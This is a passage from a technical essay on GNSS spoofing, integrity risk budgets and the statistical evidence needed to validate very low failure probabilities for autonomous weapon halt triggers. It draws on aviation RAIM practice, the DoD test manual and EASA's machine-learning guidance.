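Other counts differ because they measure different things. Aviation authorities received about 6,000 spoofing reports in one year, a quarter of them from aircraft on approach. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* gives the year as 2024, but RNT Foundation's summary of that article, *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), gives it as 2025. The summary also quotes an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher, or about 300,000. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ cites more than 430,000 incidents in 2024, but that includes jamming. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines,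 estimated 59 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022, according to The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025).

The problem has also spread. Besides the regions around the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026) lists airspace over Iceland, Argentina and Brazil. On 25 November 2026, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, listed 49 regions affected in the previous 30 days, with signs of spoofing in ten.

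EASA finds regions of jamming by looking for a fall in the category that aircraft broadcast to show how well they know their own position. This self-check can miss spoofing, because a deceived receiver can still report a high category. EASA therefore finds regions of spoofing by looking for consecutive positions that would require a physically impossible speed.

A spoofed receiver passes its false position, time and altitude to other cockpit systems, so maps shift and clocks jump. OPSGROUP's greatest concern was the system that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. After spoofing, it often gives false alarms, even when the real GPS signal has returned, and crews may learn to ignore it. EASA wants reports of crews who respond to such alarms by climbing steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. OPSGROUP also worried about receivers that look normal after spoofing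 but still hold false data, which is another reason for a weapon to regain permission to engage only slowly.

In a safety bulletin revised in July 2026, EASA asks providers of air traffic control and navigation services to keep ground-based navigation aids working, airlines to train crews and have procedures that don't rely on satellites, and manufacturers to explain how their equipment behaves under interference. Nearly all of this depends on a source outside the satellite system, such as a radio beacon or a controller's radar. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (Franklin, 2026) says that even with such sources available, crews may not know at first whether the trouble is a technical fault in their own aircraft or affects the whole area. A munition would have the same difficulty, with fewer sources to check against.

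### Why a past frequency does not bound an enemy

OPSGROUP found no case of a spoofer deliberately targeting a civil aircraft. Airliners mostly fly through interference that states create in regional conflicts. A weapon is more likely to be the intended target, which undermines its risk budget by the following argument:

1. To bound the risk of an unwarned error, a designer needs a probability for every fault that the check can miss.
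2. For natural faults, the designer takes that probability from experience and assumes that the causes will carry on as before.
3. An enemy chooses the fault, and may do so after learning how the check works.
4. The past frequency of an attack therefore reflects earlier choices against earlier defences, and does not limit how often the next weapon will face it.
5. A risk figure that relies on that frequency is therefore not a bound.

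Premise 1 doesn't apply to every fault an enemy can choose. The protection level equation covers the worst possible size of each monitored fault, as if an enemy had picked it, and uses a prior only for whether the fault is present. Suppose an enemy can corrupt any one of the four sensors by any amount, and the designer assumes that this is certain to happen. If the receiver also monitors pairs of faults, in case another sensor fails naturally, the protection level is 22.5 metres. This is looser than 14.9 metres, but it doesn't depend on how often the enemy attacks. The argument is therefore about attacks that reach all the measurements at once.

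Walter and colleagues state the three assumptions that premise 2 requires: the chance of a fault is proportional to the length of time, one fault does not make another more likely, and the fault rate stays constant. An enemy can break all three by attacking when the weapon is about to strike, repeating whatever succeeded, and increasing the effort once the weapon enters service.

Premise 3 is the most open to question, since an enemy may not know the design or may lack the equipment. But suppose a check always catches nine kinds of deception and always misses a tenth. It will miss 10 per cent of attempts in a trial that uses each kind equally often, but 100 per cent if an enemy learns which kind works and uses only that kind. Secrecy helps for a while, though nobody can say for how long, and an enemy may learn the design by recovering munitions that failed to explode.

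Past frequencies still have some use under Premise 4. An airline can reasonably use last month's interference to plan next week's flights, although the fivefold rise in 2024 shows how quickly such figures go out of date. A military planner can also judge an attack likely or unlikely, but can't enter that judgment in a budget of 10⁻⁷ as if it were a measured failure rate. Walter and colleagues take a similar view of natural faults, saying that nobody should pursue Advanced RAIM without believing that some safe set of parameters will describe future behaviour.

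### Signal authentication

One defence is to make false signals recognisable. Galileo has offered civil users cryptographic authentication of its navigation messages since 2025, and military receivers can use encrypted signals. With a 40-bit authentication code, a blind guess succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. That probability doesn't depend on how determined the enemy is, so a risk budget can include it.

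It covers only guessing, however. The budget must also allow for stolen keys and software flaws, whose probabilities depend partly on the enemy. Authenticating the message also doesn't authenticate the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance to the satellite. Nor does authentication protect against honest mistakes. The false GLONASS orbits of April 2014 came from the real operator and would have carried valid signatures.

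### Independent sensors and worst-case bounds

A weapon could also compare its satellite position with sensors that work on other physical principles, such as a camera that recognises landmarks or a radar that measures the terrain below. False satellite signals don't alter the terrain, but they can still affect a sensor indirectly. Satellite data continually correct the inertial unit, for example, so spoofing can cause drift in positions that combine the two, which EASA lists as a symptom. An inertial unit provides an independent check only if the weapon stops using satellite data to correct it before the spoofing begins.

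With independent sensors, a designer can avoid assigning a prior probability to spoofing by assuming that every satellite measurement is false and calculating what bound the other sensors can support. Suppose the four sensors on the line all depend on satellites, and the fifth does not. The fifth then has to meet the risk budget alone. Its prior fault probability of 10⁻⁵ is a hundred times the permitted 10⁻⁷, so there is still no finite bound. With two such sensors, equally accurate and failing independently, the weapon can ignore the satellites and check the two against each other. The protection level is then 29 metres, whether or not anyone is spoofing.

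This is the best of the replies for position, but the designer must still assume that the enemy cannot corrupt certain sensors, instead of estimating how often the enemy will attack. Engineers can test that assumption by trying to corrupt those sensors, but they can't test a guess about the enemy's intentions that way. If an enemy can falsify the landmarks too, the bound of 29 metres no longer holds. The cautious rule also has the drawback that an enemy can halt the weapon by making its sensors disagree, as it can by jamming them.

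### Limits on area and time

The remaining reply is to restrict the mission rather than change the sensors. If the flight is short, the munition can do without satellites. In the earlier example, the bound on a munition's position error was 10 metres when it lost GPS and grew by 1 metre per second. If the munition deliberately stopped using satellites at that point, the bound after 40 seconds would be 50 metres, whatever false signals arrived in the meantime. This requires a trustworthy starting position, which a launch crew may be able to confirm by other means.

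Some limits on a weapon fail when its navigation fails. A weapon that checks its permitted area against a spoofed position may leave that area without detecting the breach. A time limit can also fail if the weapon takes the time from the satellites, because spoofing can change that time. A limited fuel supply, or a timer running on the weapon's own clock, would still hold.

### One object that misleads three sensors

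Suppose an enemy places a decoy beside an occupied house, and the weapon's camera, infrared sensor and radar all identify it as a tank. In trials, each sensor mistook one non-tank in a hundred for a tank, so a designer who treated their errors as independent would expect all three to be wrong together one time in a million. This decoy misleads all three every time. If one in 500 of the objects the weapon examines is such a decoy, all three sensors will be wrong together at least 2,000 times as often as the designer expected, and the enemy decides how many decoys there are.

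Authentication helps little in this case. It can protect the weapon's reference library and the commander's messages, and a coded transponder can identify friendly vehicles. But the light, heat and radar echoes that the sensors detect come from the object itself, and an enemy tank carries no cryptographic signature to verify.

Using three kinds of sensor generally helps, because a decoy that misleads only the camera would fail and a better one costs the enemy more. But it has already failed against this decoy, and a fourth sensor would help only if it measured something the decoy doesn't imitate. Evidence about the object's past may be more useful than another view of its surface. If a drone saw the object drive out of a barracks and fire its gun, and has tracked it continuously since, the object is unlikely to be a decoy.

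A worst-case rule would treat "decoy" as a class that appearance alone can never exclude. The recogniser's set would then always contain at least {tank, decoy}, and the weapon would halt unless the commander had put both on the list. Listing both might be acceptable in open desert, where a strike on a decoy with nobody near it wastes a munition but harms no one. Beside the house, the commander would leave "decoy" off the list and the weapon would halt. The rule therefore limits the harm from a mistake when it cannot limit the chance of one. Someone must still decide which deceptions are credible, because if any vehicle could pass for a tank, the set would contain every class and the weapon would never engage.

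Limits on the mission work similarly. Keeping the weapon away from houses protects the people in this example, and a short mission soon after reconnaissance leaves less time to set up decoys. But halving the search area doesn't necessarily halve the number of decoys the weapon meets, because an enemy who learns where the weapon may operate can put all its decoys there.

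## What evidence a very small probability needs

Enemy decoys are one reason to doubt a stated risk of 10⁻⁷. Another is a shortage of data, which is a problem even when nobody interferes. An airline that made a thousand approaches a day without a single unwarned error would need about 80 years to show, by counting alone, that the risk per approach is below 10⁻⁷. Aviation therefore combines the satellites' service history with published commitments from their operators, continuous monitoring and deliberately pessimistic error curves.

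### The record behind the GPS and Galileo figures

The FAA's *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring Performance Analysis Report* (2025) gives the fault probabilities now in use and lists the known faults. The implied rates in this table follow from its counts.

| | GPS | Galileo |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite fault rate in use, per hour | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Probability of a constellation-wide fault at any moment | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
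| Period of the record | January 2008 to June 2023 | January 2020 to June 2023 |
| Single-satellite faults in the record | 7 | 4 |
| Satellite fault rate implied by the record, per hour | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

The implied rates use a formula from Walter and colleagues, (k + ½)/T, where k is the number of faults and T is the observation time in satellite-hours. The extra half keeps the estimate above zero when there have been no faults. Thirty GPS satellites add 30 satellite-hours every hour, so T is about 4.1 million for GPS. For both constellations, the rate in use is more than four times the implied rate.

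That margin is useful because faults don't occur at even intervals. GPS had five between 2009 and mid-2012, none for the next ten years, and then two within four months. In the latest, in January 2023, a data update introduced a 27-metre clock error that lasted three hours, while the satellite kept broadcasting a healthy status. Walter and colleagues observed in 2019 that operators seemed to be getting faster at catching faults, but the two later faults lasted longer than any of the first five. Walter and colleagues also recommend assuming at least one more fault than has been observed, so that the next one doesn't immediately invalidate the published rate.

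Even this record contains errors. The FAA gives the average duration of the seven GPS faults as 29 minutes, but the durations it lists average 51. Its start and end times for the Galileo faults match those of earlier GPS faults to the minute, so they are probably a copying mistake. The duration matters because engineers multiply it by the fault rate to get the probability that a satellite is faulty at a given moment. The FAA also lists three Galileo faults between January 2020 and July 2022, whereas Alonso Alonso's *Galileo Broadcast Ephemeris and Clock Errors and Observed Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* reports one. The definition of a fault may explain part of the difference, since Alonso Alonso counted only errors above 39.78 metres.

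The GPS record is too short to support the probability now used for constellation-wide faults, 10⁻⁸. Even with no such fault observed, reaching that figure with the formula of Walter and colleagues would take about 5,700 years of data, if each fault lasted an hour. In 2019 they recommended 10⁻⁴ for GPS. The US government then committed to 10⁻⁸ in its 2020 performance standard, and the ten-thousandfold reduction rests almost entirely on that commitment.

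*Advanced RAIM* argues that service history could never guarantee such low fault probabilities, even if the fault rate stayed constant, so a constellation's operator also needs to publish commitments. The operator knows about its own software checks and planned changes, which outsiders cannot infer from past signals. Galileo's operator added fault probabilities for aviation users to its commitments in July 2021, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo OS SDD*. But *Advanced RAIM* says an operator is unlikely to accept liability for breaking such a commitment, and each country's aviation authority has to decide whether to trust the commitment.

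Monitoring then tests whether the satellites meet the commitments. Gerhard Berz of Eurocontrol, in a September 2026 presentation also called *Advanced RAIM*, describes using a worldwide network of receivers to update the fault probabilities each month. Aircraft will start with default values tied to the operators' minimum commitments. He expects horizontal guidance from about 2026 and vertical guidance from about 2030. Regulators also run their own checks. In July 2026 the British regulator received GMV's *Integrity and Continuity Analysis for GPS* (2026), which compares GPS performance from April to June with ICAO's requirements.

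A weapon manufacturer could also publish a commitment, and a defence ministry could monitor it. But the ministry would lack anything comparable to the 4.1 million hours of satellite observation, during which more than a hundred ground stations could check each satellite independently.

### Covering the tails

Fault probabilities cover failures, but healthy measurements also have errors. Engineers describe these errors with a normal curve wide enough to overbound them. In simple terms, the curve must predict errors of any given size or larger at least as often as they occur.

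Suppose a healthy measurement has a standard deviation of 1 metre 99 per cent of the time and 4 metres the rest of the time (invented figures), which gives an overall standard deviation of 1.07 metres. Under a normal curve with that standard deviation, an error of 10 metres or more would be practically impossible, but one occurs about once in 8,000 measurements. A normal curve that covers all errors up to 20 metres needs a standard deviation of 3.4 metres, more than three times the real one. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (2026) describes this inflation as a persistent problem with normal curves.

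No finite data set can show how errors are distributed beyond the largest one it contains. Aviation limits this problem by using the error curve only up to a fixed point. GPS counts an error as a fault once it exceeds 4.42 times the standard deviation that the satellite broadcasts. A normally distributed error is that large about once in 100,000 times, which matches the satellite fault probability of 10⁻⁵. Galileo's multiplier is 4.17, which matches a fault probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵. Engineers therefore need to verify the curve only up to that point. They treat any larger error as a fault of unknown size and handle it with solution separation.

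The FAA checks the overbound every quarter. GPS satellites usually broadcast a standard deviation of 2.4 metres for their errors. From April to June 2023, a curve 0.487 times as wide, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 metres, was enough to cover the worst satellite's errors. A recogniser's mistakes have no size in metres, so designers can't cover them by widening a curve.

### Is the stated risk believable?

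*Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes integrity, which concerns whether the risk of hazardous, unwarned use is low enough for the operation, from credibility, which concerns whether the evidence and the model justify the stated risk or uncertainty. Two people who agree that a permitted risk of 10⁻⁷ is low enough can still disagree about whether the system achieves it.

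In one hypothetical scenario, the position error is currently small, but the designers have overlooked a dependence between sensors, so the system reports too little uncertainty. Independent validation can show that the reported uncertainty is wrong even though nothing hazardous has happened.

The four sensors on a line show how much such an oversight can matter. Each has a standard deviation of 5 metres, and the protection level of 14.9 metres is valid only if their noise is independent. If 30 per cent of the variance instead comes from a shared source, such as air temperature, the standard deviation of the average rises from 2.5 to 3.4 metres. The consistency check cannot detect this shared noise, and even with no fault present, the error exceeds 14.9 metres about 1.5 times in 100,000, which is 150 times the permitted risk.

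A weapon with these sensors might land within a few metres of the aim point throughout a month of trials even though its halt trigger relied on a false bound. A tester who looked only for wrong strikes would probably miss the problem, but could probably detect it from a few dozen independent readings by comparing the spread of the errors with the reported 2.5 metres. Testing the assumptions behind a small probability can therefore take far fewer trials than testing the probability itself.

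The reverse mistake is to treat one bad outcome as proof that the stated risk is wrong. Even if the risk of a wrong strike really is 1 in 1,000, one will sometimes happen. Yan and colleagues say that a hazardous event calls for an investigation but doesn't by itself prove that the risk exceeds the requirement.

### Three thousand trials or thirty million

Sometimes a tester has no model to examine and can only count failures in repeated trials. If a halt trigger fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes all n, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. For large n this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

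| Risk to show, with 95 per cent confidence | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails | Trials if two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million | 47 million | 63 million |

At ten trials a day, 3,000 trials would take most of a year, and 30 million would take more than 8,000 years. Even at one trial a minute, day and night, 30 million would take 57 years.

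A test that permits no failures can also reject good weapons. A weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the permitted rate, would still fail the 3,000-trial test about a quarter of the time. If the test instead ran 4,700 trials and allowed one failure, that weapon would pass 92 per cent of the time, and the protection against accepting a bad weapon would be the same.

These numbers are smaller if testers create the dangerous condition deliberately. Suppose 1 engagement in 100 contains something that should make the weapon halt. The trigger can miss 1 in 10 of those cases and still keep the overall risk at 1 in 1,000, and 30 staged cases without a miss would be enough to show that it misses no more than that. But this reduction depends on the 1-in-100 figure, which needs its own evidence and which an enemy can change.

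### What makes a trial count for less

The rule of 3/n requires independent trials. If a team makes 100 runs a day for 30 days, with the same vehicles and weather each day, it has 3,000 results. In the worst case, the runs on a given day all succeed or fail together, so there are only 30 independent results and the upper bound is about 10 per cent. A correlation of 0.1 between runs on the same day reduces the 3,000 runs to the equivalent of about 275 independent ones and raises the bound from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent. The Hong Kong drives had the same problem, with thousands of readings but only a few dozen independent samples.

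GLONASS is a strong example of such clustering. Walter and colleagues report two single-satellite faults in 2015, its best year, followed by 31, 16 and 7 in the next three years. Satellites that had failed once were much more likely to fail again soon. The researchers declined to validate the operator's draft fault rate because they were not confident that the past would predict the future.

Trials also have to resemble the operation. If the weapon is for use in towns and only 300 of the 3,000 trials took place there, the relevant bound is 1 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. Testers can correct for such a mismatch if they know about it and have enough trials in each setting, but not for conditions that never occurred on the range. More trials on familiar backgrounds, for example, would not have revealed how badly Shaya's radar recogniser did on new ones.

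Retraining raises a harder problem because it can change the recogniser's behaviour across all inputs. A new version might fix one confusion and introduce another. Strictly, the count goes back to zero unless the developers can show that the change did not affect the tested behaviour.

Repeated testing also makes a lucky pass more likely. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions, each of which fails once in 1,000 trials on average, and each gets 3,000 fresh trials. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score, but the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 64 per cent. If the developer fields that version and discards the rest, its test result looks like much stronger evidence than it is.

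### Can anything replace the missing trials?

A computer can simulate 30 million engagements, and simulation is very good at finding failures. One failure in a realistic simulation is a reason to fix the weapon, but the absence of failures is less informative. If the simulator omits a kind of glare that causes one wrong strike in 10,000 engagements, 30 million simulated engagements will not reveal the problem. The real risk is at most the simulated risk plus the probability that reality differs from the simulation in some way that matters. If the team has compared the two in 3,000 real engagements and found no important difference, that second probability could still be 1 in 1,000, and running more simulations would not reduce it.

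Splitting the claim between two monitors looks more promising. If the monitors are independent and each misses one dangerous case in 1,000, both will miss the same case one time in a million. Testing each separately takes 3,000 staged cases, or 6,000 in total, while testing the pair directly would take 3 million.

As with Raytheon's go/no-go check, that works only if the two monitors rarely fail together. If a shared cause makes the second monitor fail in 1 per cent of the cases that the first one misses, the combined risk is about 1 in 90,000, eleven times the claimed one in a million. To confirm the claimed figure by counting, testers would have to study about 3,000 misses by the first monitor. At one miss in 1,000 cases, they would need 3 million cases to collect that many. They can save time by switching the first monitor off or feeding it false data, but this tests only the failures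 they have thought of.

A third possibility is to record every use after the weapon enters service, which is how GPS built up its history. A hundred thousand engagements without a wrong strike would support an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the probability of a wrong strike, provided that investigators would have found any that occurred. If they would find only one in ten, the bound is ten times looser. A network of receivers can establish within hours whether a satellite failed, but evidence of a wrong strike may be under rubble in enemy territory, and the attacker may not want to look for it. Recording is still worthwhile, particularly if the weapon stores its sensor data and its reasons for halting or continuing. But it cannot justify the first engagement, and the people it was meant to protect are exposed to the risk while the early evidence is collected.

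The remaining option is for the planner to claim less. A planner could accept 1 in 1,000 for one recogniser version, on closed military roads, by day, and run all 3,000 trials under those conditions. This is the most honest of the four options, and it resembles Advanced RAIM's plan to begin with horizontal guidance. Its drawbacks are that 1 in 1,000 is ten thousand times higher than 10⁻⁷, and that the figure no longer applies once the weapon leaves the tested conditions, so something has to check that the weapon is still within them.

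### The Pentagon's test manual

The US Department of Defense (DoD) Manual 5000.101, on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, addresses several of these problems (DoD, 2024). Testers must keep an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the training data and that developers never see. The set has to represent real operations and include unfamiliar and erroneous inputs, and it should grow until it covers the operational space "with statistical significance".

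According to the manual, training on the same data can produce a different model each time. Test plans must specify when and how often developers train the models, and which tests they will repeat afterwards. Programmes also need a plan for noticing changes in the system or its environment that call for more testing, and testers must be able to detect promptly when incoming data drift from what the model learned. Any simulation that supplements live tests must go through formal validation.

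The manual also comes close to specifying a halt trigger. Testers must support monitoring of fielded systems, and the manual's examples include automatic disengagement and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. But it sets no deadline for disengaging and no limit on how often a system may fail to disengage.

The manual also sets no general failure rate, confidence level or minimum number of trials. It requires each programme to report measures such as accuracy, precision (the share of declared targets that are real) and recall (the share of real targets that the system finds). Accuracy and precision depend on the mix of objects in the test, and none of the three is a risk per engagement. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance (CNAS 2025).

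The manual as issued also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. A programme manager could follow the manual carefully and still field a weapon after either 300 or 30,000 trials, depending on the programme's own test plan.

Published research does not supply the missing evidence. For example, the scores that Liezenga and colleagues reported for publicly available detectors are of little use for estimating how often a fielded weapon would fail to halt.

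### Machine learning in civil aviation

Civil regulators have not simply applied 10⁻⁷ to neural networks either. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that the evidence should be proportionate to the safety risk and to how heavily the operation relies on the system. EASA says applicants should define the conditions in which the system will work, show that the training data represent those conditions, test abnormal cases, and monitor performance for drift afterwards. The paper gives no failure probability that a machine-learning component must meet.

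Much of this framework is still a proposal. EASA published its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI for consultation in November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA proposed guidance that explores "advanced automation", including operations with no human user present. A weapon that selects and engages targets without further human input would be closest to that category, which has the newest guidance.

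In a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the framework initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be and prevents safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service. The second restriction lets evidence about a model accumulate, because a model that changes every night never has more than a day's record. EASA would also ask for less evidence about an AI tool if something independent fully verifies its output. The closest equivalent for a weapon would be to have a person check every declaration the recogniser makes against other evidence before the attack.

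The runway camera study assumed a fault probability of 10⁻⁴ for each point but had no calibrated fault rate to support it. Even for this narrow task, confirming that figure by counting errors would take about 30,000 independent images for each point the network has to find, with that point never misplaced. Thirty thousand frames from a few hundred landings would not be enough, because neighbouring frames show the same runway in the same light.
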